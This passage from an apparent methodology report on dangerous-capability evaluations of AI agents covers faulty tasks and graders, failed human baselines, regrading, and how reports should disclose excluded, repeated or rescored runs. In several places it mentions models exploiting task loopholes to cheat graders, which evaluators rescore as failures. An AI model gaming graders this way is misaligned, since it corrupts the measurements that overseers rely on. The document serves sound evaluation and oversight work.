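Closing the loophole works better, but a capable model may find another one. Each round of repairs takes staff time, and an evaluation before a model's release usually has a deadline. If the deadline arrives before the repairs are finished, the evaluator should treat how the model would have done without cheating as unknown.

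Repairing the few longest tasks would bring most of the benefit, because they influence the time horizon so much. METR usually runs each task six times, so rerunning all five tasks of 16 hours or more would add 30 runs to the 1,368 in a full evaluation, though these runs would be among the slowest and most expensive.

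## Faulty tasks, faulty graders and failed human attempts

A loophole is one of several faults that can spoil every run of a task. If a crash ends one run out of six, the other five still count, but if the task itself is faulty, the evaluator has to decide what to do about all six runs and about every other model's results on that task.

### Why evaluators drop whole tasks

Some tasks turn out to be impossible for the agent even though people have completed them. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) list several ways this can happen. A software library may have disappeared from the internet, a website may block bots, or the human testers may have relied on information the agent doesn't have. The instructions may also have two reasonable readings, only one of which earns marks.

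Other tasks have a grader that rejects correct answers or accepts bad ones. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites UTBoost, a study of SWE-bench, which is a collection of real software problems for agents to fix. The study found that some wrong fixes passed SWE-bench's tests, and that adding better tests changed the ranking of the agents.

Evaluators also drop tasks whose answers have leaked and tasks that won't run on their machines. In several 2025 system cards, OpenAI reported results for only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked for faults. OpenAI said it had validated these 477 on its own infrastructure, and explained in its GPT-4.1 announcement that the solutions to the other 23 could not run there.

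GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% on the 477 tasks. Counting the missing 23 as failures lowers the score to 52.1%, which OpenAI also reported, and counting them as successes raises it to 56.7%. These two bounds are 4.6 points apart for any model. OpenAI left out the same tasks each time, for a technical reason, so the omission did little to distort comparisons among its own models. But a lead of a point or two over another company's model that was tested on all 500 tasks could have come entirely from the omission.

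### Checking only the surprises

Evaluators usually discover faulty tasks because a score looks odd. METR's guidelines treat a score much higher than those on similarly difficult tasks as a warning sign, and they call for people to read the runs that fell short of full marks. Both are sensible ways to find faults, but they can miss a fault that produces neither an unusually high score nor a run short of full marks.

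Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the model either always solves a task or never does. Eighty tasks are sound, and the model solves 40 of them. Ten are impossible, and ten have faulty graders that accept any answer. The recorded score is 50%, which matches the model's score on the sound tasks because the two kinds of fault cancel out. An evaluator who checks only the failures finds the ten impossible tasks, drops them and reports 50 out of 90, or 56%. One who checks only the successes drops the ten tasks with faulty graders and reports 40 out of 90, or 44%. Both scores are less accurate than the original, even though each evaluator removed only faulty tasks.

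Excluding tasks for doubtful faults distorts the score further. Most long tasks contain something that a determined reader could object to, such as a vague sentence in the instructions. If the evaluator who checks the failures finds arguable faults in eight of the 40 sound tasks that the model failed and drops them too, the score rises to 50 out of 82, or 61%. The sound tasks that the model solved have just as many vague sentences, but they all stay in the count because nobody checks them.

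The bias can also favour one model over another. If the evaluator investigates the tasks on which a new model did unexpectedly badly and removes the faulty ones, the remaining set suits that model, and an older model tested on the same set will look weaker.

Evaluators can avoid this by checking tasks in ways that don't depend on the model's score. Before the new model arrives, they can check that a known correct solution passes every task and that an agent that does nothing fails every task. If they have time to read only some tasks closely, they can choose them at random.

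### A grader that never ran

Grading faults can have a large effect on scores without making the results look strange. Liu studied results on TAU-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests by consulting and changing a company's database. The grader compares the final database with the one a reference solution would produce. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, had run nine models on the airline version with two scaffolds. HAL's own general-purpose scaffold, Generalist, scored 13 points lower than a scaffold written for TAU-bench on the 41 tasks that involve the database.

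The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and Generalist often sent a closing message and left without triggering that ending. The grader scored 98% of the runs with the specialised scaffold but only 51% of those with Generalist. HAL recorded the ungraded runs as failures, so a reader could easily mistake missing grades for evidence that a general-purpose agent is worse at customer service.

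Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the original environment and applied the benchmark's grading rule, without rerunning any model. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the gap between the scaffolds closed. Grading every run also reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise rankings among HAL's 27 sets of results.

Dropping the ungraded runs would also have been a mistake. Accuracy was 0.30 across all runs and 51% of runs were graded, so about 59% of the graded runs succeeded. The true success rate is nearer 43%, because only about a quarter of the ungraded runs turned out to be successes. Counting the ungraded runs as all failures or all successes would have given worst-case bounds of 30% and 79%, which are correct but not very useful when the answer was already in the saved records.

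Part of the improvement may not reflect ability, because on many of these tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database and an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change, Generalist's score rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu confirmed that all 23 ungraded runs that passed these harder tasks contained the required change. The comparison between scaffolds is still fair, since the specialised scaffold had already benefited from the same lenient rule.

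The replay, however, may slightly undercount successes. When Liu tried it on Generalist runs that HAL had already graded, it reproduced the recorded result in 84% of cases. In almost all the others, it marked a recorded success as a failure.

### A grader that changed what it was grading

A different fault in the same benchmark raised scores instead. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports 4,320 runs of TAU-bench's retail version, using 30 tasks, four agents, six models to play the customer, two languages and three repetitions. According to the original labels, the agents succeeded in 94.3% of the runs.

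TAU-bench's grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database, carrying out the reference solution and recording the result, and it leaves the database in that state. This does not affect the benchmark's own software, which uses the grader's first score. Chen's software scored each run again after the conversation had ended. By then the database already held the result of the reference solution, so the grader compared the correct answer with itself, and an agent that had changed nothing could pass.

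Chen replayed every recorded action on a clean database, and the success rate fell to 65.5%. To check the replay, Chen used 137 runs that had hit the step limit and so never reached the faulty code. Their results did not change. The 33,402 tool responses in the replay also matched the saved ones exactly.

The fault inflated some agents' scores more than others. Correcting it lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score by 24 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's by 34, which moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third, though its original lead was small enough to be chance. Every run whose result changed went from success to failure, and scores on nine of the 30 tasks fell by more than 40 points each. Subtracting the average error from every score would therefore have left both the ranking and the individual task scores wrong.

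Someone looking for odd scores would have had little reason to investigate either fault, since 30% and 94% are both believable results for an agent. Chen recommends scoring a finished run twice and requiring the same result, and testing whether grading has altered the database. Chen also planted seven types of fault in three graders to see whether a fuller set of eight checks would catch them. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faulty versions whose behaviour differed measurably from the correct grader's. They missed a grader that hides its own errors. Chen devised both the faults and the checks, so the checks would probably do less well on faults that nobody has thought of.

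Faulty grading can also corrupt the transcripts that reviewers use to judge whether a run is valid. TAU-bench's grader runs the reference solution through the same software the agent uses, so the solution's steps are added to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found these steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools at all, yet the list contained the complete reference solution. A reviewer could mistake this for evidence that the agent was skilled or that the answer had leaked.

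### Suspected memorisation

If a model has seen a task's solution in training, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. The evaluator can then drop the task, but suspicion alone is a poor reason to do so, because evaluators mainly suspect the tasks where the model did best.

In its guidelines, METR asks for specific evidence of memorisation. The model might quote a published solution word for word, or write a finished program straight out when the task normally takes repeated testing and debugging. It might also score highly while showing little understanding of the problem. A higher score than on other tasks is not enough by itself. If the evidence suggests that memorisation significantly raised a task's score, the evaluator excludes the task and recalculates the weights of the others. If several tasks are affected, the evaluator may have to write replacements.

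Dropping a task changes the weights of the remaining tasks, which can matter as much as losing the task's score. The example evaluation protocol that METR (2024) published alongside its guidelines sorts tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below. It averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total L, and converts the total into a time horizon of 4^L minutes. METR now fits a curve instead. Suppose one level has four tasks, and the model always solves one of them and never the others. That level adds 0.25 to L. If the evaluator drops the solved task as memorised, the level adds nothing, and the time horizon shrinks by 29%, regardless of how the model did on the other levels.

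For example, leaving out the public tasks in METR's current suite cut Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The 34 public tasks include all five from RE-Bench, a set of long AI research problems. Most other models' estimates changed by only 5 to 10%, so METR compared Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to find out why its estimate changed more.

It came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in none to half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Memorising the answers would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program or an AI model perform better.

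METR thought the scores were probably legitimate and kept the public tasks. That seems right on this evidence, though results on a few similar tasks written after the model's training would be stronger evidence than the developer's assurance. Dropping all the public tasks as a precaution would have understated the model's ability in AI research, the area METR was worried about.

Training can also inflate scores even if no answers leak. *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the leading models of 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could raise a model's time horizon by training it on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. The model would have real skill at those problems, so dropping the tasks would be wrong, but its estimated time horizon would be a less reliable guide to its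 performance on other work of the same length.

### What happens when people fail the task

Evaluators leave out human attempts as well as model runs. METR sets a task's length using only the human attempts that succeed. When several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. If nobody succeeds or nobody tries, a researcher estimates the length.

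Suppose two people complete a task in two hours and eight hours, for a geometric mean of four hours. A third person gives up after ten hours. METR's method leaves out that attempt, even though this person would have needed more than ten hours to finish. Counting the attempt as ten hours would raise the mean to 5.4 hours, and the true mean for all three would be higher still.

Ignoring failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, since slower people are more likely to run out of time or patience. Models' time horizons are then underestimated. If every task really takes 36% longer than its label says, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks labelled four hours has a time horizon of 5.4 hours rather than four.

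*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated the size of this effect from METR's data. Including the failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. If that range applies to Opus 4.6, its time horizon rises from 12 hours to roughly 15 to 18. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes sense because multiplying every model's estimate by the same factor leaves the ratios between models unchanged.

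METR (2026) explained that it had left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and acknowledged that including them would increase its estimates of task length. The usual way to include them is survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study before it ends. It treats a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours.

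METR's reason is weaker for some failures than for others. Survival analysis correctly handles someone who stops after an hour because of a family emergency, since it assumes only that they would have needed more than an hour. It works badly for someone who finishes quickly after misreading the instructions, because they might have completed the real task just as quickly. It is also of little use for people who lacked the necessary skill and would never have finished.

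In the reanalysis, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, and asked METR for the data. If METR had, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The newest models are the ones that can do those tasks, so they would be the most underrated, and progress would be faster than the trend suggests. ErnestScribbler also says that AI wrote practically all the analysis code, though the code is public.

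Many of the tasks that matter most now have no data on failed human attempts. METR notes that most of its longer tasks have no timed human attempts at all. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as one reason not to take the estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, along with the estimate's confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Finding people to time is even harder for the far longer tasks in METR's November update.

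Other errors in the human times may cancel out some of the increase. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest probably rank that high partly because someone overestimated their length. When METR tried to correct for this, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR considered the size of the correction very uncertain. The two adjustments are similar in size and opposite in direction, so a reader who knows about only one of them could be misled.

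*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses human failures in another way. It measures the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than METR's human testers, rather than the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. If people complete only 40% of the 16-hour tasks they attempt, a model that completes 45% is ahead of them, even though its ordinary time horizon is below 16 hours. Models have improved much more steeply by this measure. However, the result depends heavily on why the people failed. If many of them lost interest, the model is beating a standard that a motivated professional would easily exceed.

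### Dropping, repairing and regrading

An evaluator who finds a faulty task can drop it, repair and rerun it, or regrade the old runs. The best choice depends mainly on whether the fault affected what the model did or only how its work was scored.

| Response | When it is suitable | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the task | Nobody can repair it in time | Evidence about that kind of task | The remaining tasks may be easier or harder on average |
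| Repair and rerun | The fault changed what the model saw or did | Staff time and new runs for every model | The repair may change the difficulty |
| Regrade saved transcripts | The fault affected only the score | Little, if the records are complete | The new grader may misread old records |

If a task was missing a file, the evaluator has to supply the file and repeat the runs. Regrading wouldn't help, because the transcripts show only what the model did without the file. If the grader rejected a correct answer, the evaluator can regrade the answer already in the transcript, because new runs would only add random variation.

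Rerunning is sometimes impossible. Chen could not recreate the 4,320 runs because the company hosting the models offered no way to fix their randomness or exact version, so replaying the saved actions was the only option. This worked because the actions in TAU-bench's records can be carried out again step by step. Chen's auditing method failed on another benchmark because the correct final state could not be reconstructed from its records.

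If evaluators could freely change a task after a model scores well on it, they could dismiss every unwelcome success as a fault in the task. METR's guidelines therefore allow changes after a high score only if a clear bug makes the task differ from its specification, or if new human attempts show that the task has become significantly easier than when people first did it.

Regrading can introduce new errors, even though it leaves the model's work unchanged. Liu tested it on τ²-bench, the successor to TAU-bench. τ²-bench has a command for grading old runs with newer software, and an update had changed what counts as success on 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Applying the update to 800 old runs changed 77 results, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, and reversed the order of two models. Comparing one model's regraded score with another's old score would have meant comparing results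 graded by different criteria.

The result was much worse in τ²-bench's telecom tasks. The command recognised one type of agent by its name, but four files used a slightly different name. For those four files, it rebuilt the test environment without some of the tools the agents had used, so many of their actions failed in the replay. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17, and the command still printed them as ordinary results. Liu was able to trace the cause because a file with the expected name kept its original score.

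An evaluator can catch such errors by first regrading some runs whose scores should not change, as Chen did with the 137. Liu also recommends that the software stop when too many replayed actions get responses that differ from the originals. The evaluator should then regrade every run of the task for every model in the comparison, including the runs that passed. If the fault affected the model's behaviour and the model is no longer available, the evaluator can neither rerun the task nor regrade it, so the outcomes are unknown.

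## What an evaluation report should say about exclusions

An evaluator might report that a model succeeded in 24% of 54 runs. From that figure alone, nobody can tell whether the evaluator planned 54 runs or 60, why any are missing, or whether someone changed scores afterwards. Decisions about crashes, refusals, cheating and faulty tasks all affect the percentage but leave no trace in it. A report should therefore give seven things along with the success rate:

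- how many runs the evaluator planned, started, scored, dropped, repeated and rescored
- the reasons, with counts for each task
- the provisional scores of the runs that the evaluator excluded or rescored
- the date of each exclusion rule and each amendment
- who made the decisions and what they could see
- coverage, overall and for each task
- the conclusion under each defensible treatment of the anomalous runs

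### The flow diagram from clinical trials

Medicine already has a good way to report exclusions. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025), a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, combines a 30-item checklist with a diagram of what happened to the patients, including how many were excluded and why.

The diagram in CONSORT (2025) follows patients from enrolment to analysis. Researchers fill in how many patients they randomised, how many received the treatment, how many they lost track of and how many they analysed. The instruction "give reasons" appears beside most of the losses. The numbers have to add up from one stage to the next, so a missing patient is easy to notice. Holman and colleagues couldn't do this sum for more than half of the animal experiments they checked.

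Most of the diagram carries over to AI evaluations. A planned run corresponds to a randomised patient, a crashed run to a patient lost to follow-up, and a refusal to one who stops taking the drug. Evaluators can also repeat or rescore a run, so their diagram needs extra lines for repeated and rescored runs.

The CONSORT checklist also includes items on how researchers handled missing data and which of their additional analyses they planned in advance. Evaluators should report both.

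### Counting the runs

For the invented evaluation of 60 cyberattack runs, the table would list 13 successes, 41 failures and six unknown outcomes. The evaluator reached these totals after repeating six crashed runs once each, under the rules set out earlier.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Runs planned (10 tasks, six runs each) | 60 |
| Attempts started, including 6 repeats | 66 |
| Attempts that crashed | 8 |
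| Runs with a valid transcript | 58 |
| Runs the model refused, outcome unknown | 4 |
| Runs scored | 54 |
| Scores changed after review | 5 |
| Final successes | 13 |
| Final failures | 41 |

An evaluator who reports only "the number of runs" could truthfully give 54, 58, 60 or 66. The planned number matters most, because readers need it to work out how many are missing. The number of attempts shows how many extra tries the model had.

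Evaluators also have to say which runs were part of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by a group of government institutes, recommends labelling every log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test run. If evaluators label each run before it starts, nobody can later pass off a disappointing test run as debugging.

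### Reasons and provisional scores

Counts for each task are more useful than totals for each cause (eight crashes, four refusals, three cheats and two grading faults).

| Task | Planned runs | Successes | Failures | Unknown | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 0 | No anomalous runs |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | One crash; the repeat succeeded |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Three cheats, rescored as failures |
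| 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | The grader accepted two wrong answers, now rescored |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 | Four refusals |
| 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | One crash; the repeat failed |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | Four crashes; two repeats failed and two crashed |
| Total | 60 | 13 | 41 | 6 | |

All four refusals were on Task 8, which the model solved both times it tried. It plausibly would have solved some of the refused runs too, though two runs are little evidence. The two unresolved crashes were on Task 10, where the model failed every run it finished, so the crashed runs would more likely have failed. A reader who saw only the totals would have no reason to treat the refusals and the crashes differently.

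Coverage also varies between tasks. It is 90% overall but only 33% on Task 8. If only Task 8 tested the ability to attack industrial equipment, the evaluation would provide very little evidence about that ability.

Evaluators should report coverage even when nothing is missing. In their main evaluation, Lin and colleagues had no infrastructure failures and reported that coverage was 100% for every combination of model and scaffold. Without that sentence, readers could not have told whether no runs were missing or some were missing but not reported.

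A provisional score is the score a run had before anyone intervened. In the example, the software first recorded 17 successes in 60 runs, or 28%, because it counted the three cheats and two wrong answers as successes and gave crashes and refusals zero. Reviewers then changed those five successes to failures, and repeating one run turned a failure into a success. Five of the six changes lowered the score. This gives readers a reason to ask whether the reviewers looked as hard for false failures, though it doesn't prove bias, since cheating and lenient grading only produce false successes.

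For a crashed run, the provisional score is usually zero and means little. The evaluator can add how far the agent got before the crash, for example that it had entered the first machine but not reached the second.

### Rules, dates and reviewers

Dates show whether the evaluator wrote a rule before or after seeing the results it affected. In the example, the evaluator might deposit the exclusion rules on 1 September, start the runs on 8 September and correct Task 7's grader on 15 September. The correction was necessary, but the report should state that the evaluator had already seen every score on that task.

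The report should state the reviewers' roles, but it need not name them. A project leader who knew that the model was one success short of the threshold could favour one result when deciding which runs had crashed, even without meaning to, whereas an engineer who saw only the server logs could not. The report should also say whether the reviewers worked for the developer.

The report should also say how often the reviewers disagreed. Suppose the two reviewers in the example agreed on every run except one of the three with cheating, and a third person had to decide how to count it. If that run had still counted as a success, the success rate would have been between 23% and 33% instead of between 22% and 32%. The disagreement made little difference here, but readers can only know that if the evaluator reports it.

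### Recalculating the result under other rules

A sensitivity analysis recalculates a result under several defensible rules to see how much it changes. The simplest kind changes one rule at a time. If the evaluator drops the six runs with unknown outcomes and counts cheats as failures, the success rate is 13 out of 54, or 24.1%. Dropping the cheats as well raises it to 25.5%. If cheats still count as failures, counting only the unresolved crashes as successes gives 26.8%, and counting only the refusals as successes gives 29.3%. None of these changes raises the rate to the 30% threshold.

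*Accelerate Bench* includes several checks of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 came second of 16 agents with 59.4%. Leaving out the three runs stopped by safety filters raises its score to 65.6%, which is still between the first-place agent's 67.4% and the third-place agent's 49.2%, though those two scores cover all 32 tasks. The ranking barely changed when the team left out the three tasks it had largely devised itself. These choices therefore matter little to a reader who cares only about the order of the leading agents.

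Changing one choice at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. A multiverse analysis avoids this by running every defensible combination of choices. Vaccaro's simulation, described earlier, covered 2,430 combinations. For the 60 runs, three ways of counting refusals, three ways of counting unresolved crashes and two ways of counting cheats make 18 combinations.

| Refusals | Cheats | Crashes count as failures | Crashes dropped | Crashes count as successes |
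|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Failures | 21.7% | 22.4% | 25.0% |
| Failures | Dropped | 22.8% | 23.6% | 26.3% |
| Dropped | Failures | 23.2% | 24.1% | 26.8% |
| Dropped | Dropped | 24.5% | 25.5% | 28.3% |
| Successes | Failures | 28.3% | 29.3% | 31.7% |
| Successes | Dropped | 29.8% | 30.9% | 33.3% |

Three combinations reach the threshold, and all three count the refusals as successes. No other choice affects the result as much. A table of hundreds of combinations is unreadable, so researchers often plot the results from lowest to highest, with the choices marked underneath. They call this plot a specification curve.

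Testing Vaccaro's combinations required new answers from the models, but an evaluator who changes only the exclusion rules can reuse the recorded scores. If the evaluator has kept the provisional scores, even 1,000 combinations would take a computer only a few seconds.

### Choosing the combinations

All the combinations should measure the same thing. If the threshold concerns what the model could do without its safeguards, the top two rows of the table don't belong in the analysis because they count refusals as failures. That leaves 12 combinations.

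A treatment is defensible if an informed colleague who had not seen the results could argue for it. The table leaves out the option of counting cheats as successes, but an evaluator who thought tricking the grader took the same skill as breaking into a network could reasonably include it.

The evaluator should list the combinations in the plan, before the runs. Someone who chooses them afterwards can leave out those that give unwelcome results, or add harmless variations until nearly every result supports the conclusion they prefer. If an unexpected problem calls for a new treatment, the evaluator can add it, dated and labeled as a later addition.

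Some combinations of choices make no sense. For instance, if evaluators rerun every attempt at a faulty task, they have no reason to also try different ways of regrading the old attempts.

### When the results straddle a danger threshold

The share of combinations below the 30% threshold is not the probability that the model is below it, because the share depends on which combinations the evaluator listed. In the table, 15 of the 18 combinations (83%) are below 30%. If the evaluator removes the six that count refusals as failures, 9 of 12 (75%) are below it, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. Averaging the 18 results has the same flaw.

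When the results fall on both sides of the threshold, the evaluation has not shown that the model is below it. A rule chosen in advance, such as the one in the example that requires the developer to add safeguards, should determine what happens next.

If there is no such rule, it is more cautious to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until there is better evidence. The table shows that Task 8 is the place to start. A version of the model that doesn't refuse could attempt it six times, and those results would replace the original six. If it succeeded four times or fewer, every combination would be below 30%. If it succeeded five or six times, whether the model crossed the threshold would still depend on how the two crashes on Task 10 are counted.

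If every combination gives a score on the same side of the threshold, the conclusion doesn't depend on those choices. It can still be wrong, because recalculating old scores won't reveal cheating that nobody noticed or an ability that the scaffold didn't draw out.

### The completed statement

With all seven items filled in, the statement for the 60 runs might read:

> The evaluator planned 60 runs (10 tasks, six runs each), started 66 attempts and scored 54 runs. Six runs crashed; the evaluator repeated each once, and two repeats also crashed. The model refused in four runs. Coverage was 90% overall, 33% on Task 8, 67% on Task 10 and 100% on the other tasks. The attached table gives reasons and provisional scores for each task. The software first recorded 17 successes. Reviewers changed five of these to failures, three for cheating and two because of a faulty grader. One repeated run succeeded,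 bringing the total to 13. The evaluator deposited the exclusion rules on 1 September, began the runs on 8 September and corrected the grader on 15 September, after seeing all the scores on the affected task. An engineer who saw only server logs identified the crashes. Two reviewers, who could see the scores and did not work for the developer, looked for cheating in every valid transcript. They disagreed about one run, and a third reviewer settled it. The success rate is 22% if the six unscored runs are counted as failures and 32% if they are counted as successes. Whether the model reaches the 30% threshold depends on how the refused runs are counted. Under the rule chosen in advance, the developer must add the extra safeguards.

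That is about 200 words, short enough for a system card.

### What existing standards ask for

The most relevant reporting standard for dangerous capability evaluations is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts. It covers how developers report tests of chemical and biological knowledge, and McCaslin and colleagues think it could easily extend to cybersecurity and AI research. Under its summary checklist, developers should give a measure of uncertainty and "specify the number of evaluation runs conducted". They should also describe results under alternative testing conditions, say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered it in advance, and mention notable disagreements about what the results mean.

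These are good requirements, but no item in the summary checklist is about dropped, repeated or rescored runs. In the example, the evaluator could give any of four figures for the number of runs. Results under alternative testing conditions might include a sensitivity analysis of exclusions, or only a test with a different prompt. Adding one question would fix most of this problem: "How many planned runs have no valid score, and why?"

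The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on automated benchmark tests, known as AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes the guidance as preliminary and voluntary. The draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" (quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026), where an item is a single question or task. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice and recommends that evaluators qualify their claims.

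Results for each task are useful only if the reader knows how many runs each one is based on. If the evaluator dropped the refusals in the example, the result for Task 8 would be 100%, with no sign that it came from two runs instead of six. Princeton's researchers also wanted evaluators to report how much results vary between runs of the same task. That would be valuable, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because two successes out of two show no variation.

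Government institutes have given more direct advice about reruns. The *Best Practice* of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators who find problems to document them, "assess whether they warrant re-running affected portions of the evaluation" and record what they did about them. It also recommends keeping full logs and calls preregistration best practice. An evaluator could do all this and still publish nothing about exclusions, because the advice is mainly about internal records. Long agent tasks, where crashes and cheating are most common, are outside its scope, though it says that many of its practices apply to them.

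The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has broader requirements. According to the same document, an appendix to the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". A result is internally valid if it is correct for the test as the evaluator ran it, externally valid if it also holds under real conditions, and reproducible if someone else could repeat the work and get a similar result.

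Biased exclusions damage internal validity, and unreported ones make a result hard to reproduce. The Code's goals of internal validity and reproducibility therefore give developers good reason to report both their exclusion rules and the number of runs excluded. But these goals don't specify what a report should include, so one developer could claim to meet them with a full account of its missing runs, and another with a sentence saying that it had removed invalid runs.

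CONSORT is therefore still the best model for counting what is missing. STREAM and the government guidance are better on matters specific to AI, such as the exact model version, the elicitation methods and the safeguards in force during the test.

### Objections

Evaluators already have most of the information they need to report exclusions. Evaluation software can record when an attempt started and how it ended, and a short program can turn those records into a table, even for the 228 tasks in METR's suite. Reading the transcripts takes the most work, but AI reviewers can help. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes them as a way to find measurement problems on a scale that people could not manage alone. A small evaluator that can't afford AI reviewers can still report the counts and state that nobody read the transcripts.

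McCaslin and colleagues note that several teams often prepare these reports under intense time pressure to meet commercial schedules. An evaluator who has written the rules and the list of combinations in advance needs little extra time at the end. The work takes longer if the results straddle the threshold and more evidence is needed, but that is a good reason to delay the release. STREAM already has developers state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release, so readers can see whether there was time to collect that evidence.

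A report can use code names for tasks and restrict access to transcripts, but it should still say how many runs were excluded. Saying that a model refused four runs of "Task 8" gives an attacker almost no help, but naming the task might, because it would show which requests the safeguards block and which they let through. Describing a loophole that a model exploited could teach later models to look for it, and publishing the tasks could put the answers into training data and ruin the test.

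A table of 18 percentages, each given to one decimal place, can look more exact than the evidence allows. For 13 successes in 54 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 15% to 37%, which is wider than the range of results in the table. The evaluator should report both the range and the confidence interval, since more runs would narrow only the latter. The figures in the main text should be rounded.

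Evaluators who report their exclusions also risk looking worse than those who don't. A reader may trust a report with no visible problems more than one that lists eight crashes and three cheats. To avoid this, whoever commissions or publishes evaluations should require every evaluator to fill in the same lines about exclusions, entering zero where there were none, so that a blank would look suspicious.

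The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the same group of government institutes, warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage gaming or limit innovation. An evaluator could, for example, file awkward failures under the heading that attracts the least attention. Giving an outside reviewer a random sample of the excluded runs would discourage this. The standard should specify which counts to report but let evaluators add new causes of exclusion, because they will keep finding problems that no existing list covers.

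### A minimum version and a full one

The International Network considers it an open question which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. For exclusions, they should first record the number of planned runs, the original scores and the dates of the rules, because nobody can reconstruct these later. Someone can still read a transcript or calculate another combination a year later if the records exist.

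The minimum version below is public and would fit in a paragraph. The full version suits evaluations that inform whether a developer releases a model or strengthens its safeguards.

| Item | Minimum version (public) | Added in the full version | Who should see the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run flow | Planned, started, scored, dropped, repeated and rescored | A separate table for each model and scaffold | Everyone |
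| Reasons | Total for each cause | Counts for each task | Everyone, with code names for sensitive tasks |
| Provisional scores | Successes before and after review | The original score of every excluded or rescored run | A trusted institute and the developer |
| Dates | When the evaluator wrote the rules and started the runs | Every amendment and the results its authors had seen | Everyone, with sensitive wording removed |
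| Reviewers | Whether they could see scores and whether they worked for the developer | Who decided what, and how often they disagreed | Everyone |
| Coverage | Overall, and the lowest for any task | Every task and model | Everyone, with code names for sensitive tasks |
| Conclusion | The lowest and highest results, and whether the treatment changes the conclusion | The full multiverse analysis | Everyone |
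| Transcripts | Whether anyone read them, and how many | The complete logs, including excluded runs | A trusted institute and, if the tasks can be shared, the developer |

The division between public and confidential parts follows the AAIMES Network's three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who need detailed findings to fix their models. When evaluators can't publish their tasks, the network suggests that they explain how they created and checked them, and perhaps give invented examples. The same approach would work for exclusions. An evaluator could describe a typical cheating run on an invented task without revealing the real task.

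Readers have to take the confidential parts of a report on trust unless someone independent has checked them. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in their report. For exclusions, the body could state that it recalculated the counts and success rates from the complete logs and read a random sample of the excluded runs.

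Several developers already share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national institutes, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The institute should still specify in its statement what it received, because if the developer had already deleted the failed attempts, the institute could confirm the arithmetic without discovering that any runs were missing.

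## Checking the exclusions in someone else's report

No existing standard requires a statement as full as the one for the 60 runs, so people who judge evaluations often have to work out what happened to the missing runs from the published numbers. They can settle some of it with arithmetic, but the rest requires access to the transcripts. In 2026, two developers gave outside evaluators access on terms that limited what the evaluators could publish.

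### What a reader can check alone

The denominator is the easiest place to start. Suppose a report describes 20 tasks with five runs each and gives a success rate of 30.9%, below a danger threshold of 35%. If each run either passes or fails and all count equally, the rate over all 100 runs would be a whole percentage, so some runs must be missing. The figure could be 30 successes out of 97, 29 out of 94, or one of several fractions with smaller denominators.

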